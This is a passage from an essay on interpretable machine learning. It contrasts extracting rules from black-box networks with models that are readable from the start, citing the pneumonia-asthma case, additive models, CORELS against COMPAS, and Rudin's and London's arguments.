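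TabPFN comes closer to the one-button ideal than anything Unica sold, but pruning it would not reveal a rule about thyroid disease. It gets its information about the patients from the table, so its weights are the same whether the table describes patients or mushrooms. Binarising the weights could at most reveal a general procedure for learning from tables. A person who wants rules has to treat the model as a black box and train a surrogate on its predictions, as TREPAN did. TabPFN-2.5's developers offer to convert its predictions for a given table into an ensemble of decision trees or a small ordinary network, but they do this to make prediction faster.

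### Models that are readable from the start

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s hospital project on pneumonia in which researchers chose readability over accuracy. Several teams had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum through a sigmoid, scored 0.77.

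A rule-learning program trained on the same data then produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home on the basis of this rule could have killed them. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the project chose logistic regression. The project used no automated modelling product, and nobody extracted rules from the network, but the rules learned directly from the data were enough to expose the danger.

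Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with generalised additive models. Such a model gives each measurement its own curve, reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

A doctor can look at each curve separately and correct one that makes no sense. The model can also include a few pairs of measurements, each drawn as a coloured map. These were the results on the pneumonia data:

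| Model | AUC | Can a doctor inspect all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | No |

The two additive models did best here, though all five scores are close. The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could delete that term. These models are not rules, however, because the reader has to add up evidence instead of checking conditions, and with dozens of curves, nobody could work out a patient's score in their head.

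Rule lists are closer to what Gorban and Duch wanted. CORELS, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez used to check their own search, takes categorical data, finds the list with the best balance of accuracy and length, and proves that no better one exists. On records of people arrested in Florida, it produced a list that predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no further arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

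Dressel and Farid (2018) found much the same in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, perhaps because re-arrest is hard to predict, in which case a more complex model would add little accuracy.

Rudin (2019) generalised from such cases in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. An imperfect explanation is sometimes wrong about what the model does, and the person relying on it can't tell when. Rudin adds that on tabular data with meaningful columns, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes once the data has been carefully prepared. One reason may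 be the Rashomon effect, in which a great many models fit the data almost equally well. When that happens, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin concludes that a black box should not be used for high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists, and suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable models perform.

The first step of this argument is a strong objection to surrogate trees and feature scores. It does not apply to the Krasnoyarsk networks, because a network pruned until a person can read it is no longer a black box. But pruning is an unusually laborious way to get a readable model, and direct methods found equally good rules with less work, as with the mushrooms.

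Some critics doubt that readability is worth insisting on. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and argues that careful testing matters more than explanation. The pneumonia case shows that testing on past records isn't enough. A network that rates asthmatic patients as low-risk does well on those records, and the error appears only when doctors start sending such patients home. A drug-style clinical trial would catch the error, but only after harming patients in the trial. A person reading the model could catch it beforehand.

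Others question whether people make good use of models they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's two inputs and their weights were better at predicting its output. They weren't better at deciding when to follow it, and seeing the weights made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. These results pose a difficulty for both Rudin's argument and rule extraction, but the participants were not property experts. A doctor who knows about asthma can read a model with relevant knowledge that they lacked.

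Rudin's conclusion also depends on the data having meaningful columns. In a photograph, each column is the brightness of one pixel, and a short rule about pixels is neither accurate nor informative. CORELS offers a readable alternative to networks for arrest records, but photographs have no equivalent. This strengthens the case for examining how image networks work, though complete rules have been hardest to extract from them.

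Some organisations are now trying to sell readable models. A project at Tampere University learns short if-then rules directly from data and offers them as a transparent alternative to random forests and XGBoost. Its pilot partners include the companies Netum and Svea. The university's own assessment is that the rules remain competitive in accuracy.

Rudin gives a commercial reason, unrelated to automation, why readable models are rare. A company can charge for a secret formula each time a court or a bank uses it, but anyone could copy a three-line rule list after seeing it once. Readable models also take effort to build, and the people who would benefit from them, such as defendants and patients, aren't the ones paying. This is an inference from incentives, like the one-button claim, but it explains why a buyer might end up with a formula using 130 pieces of information when two would be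 enough, which the one-button claim doesn't.
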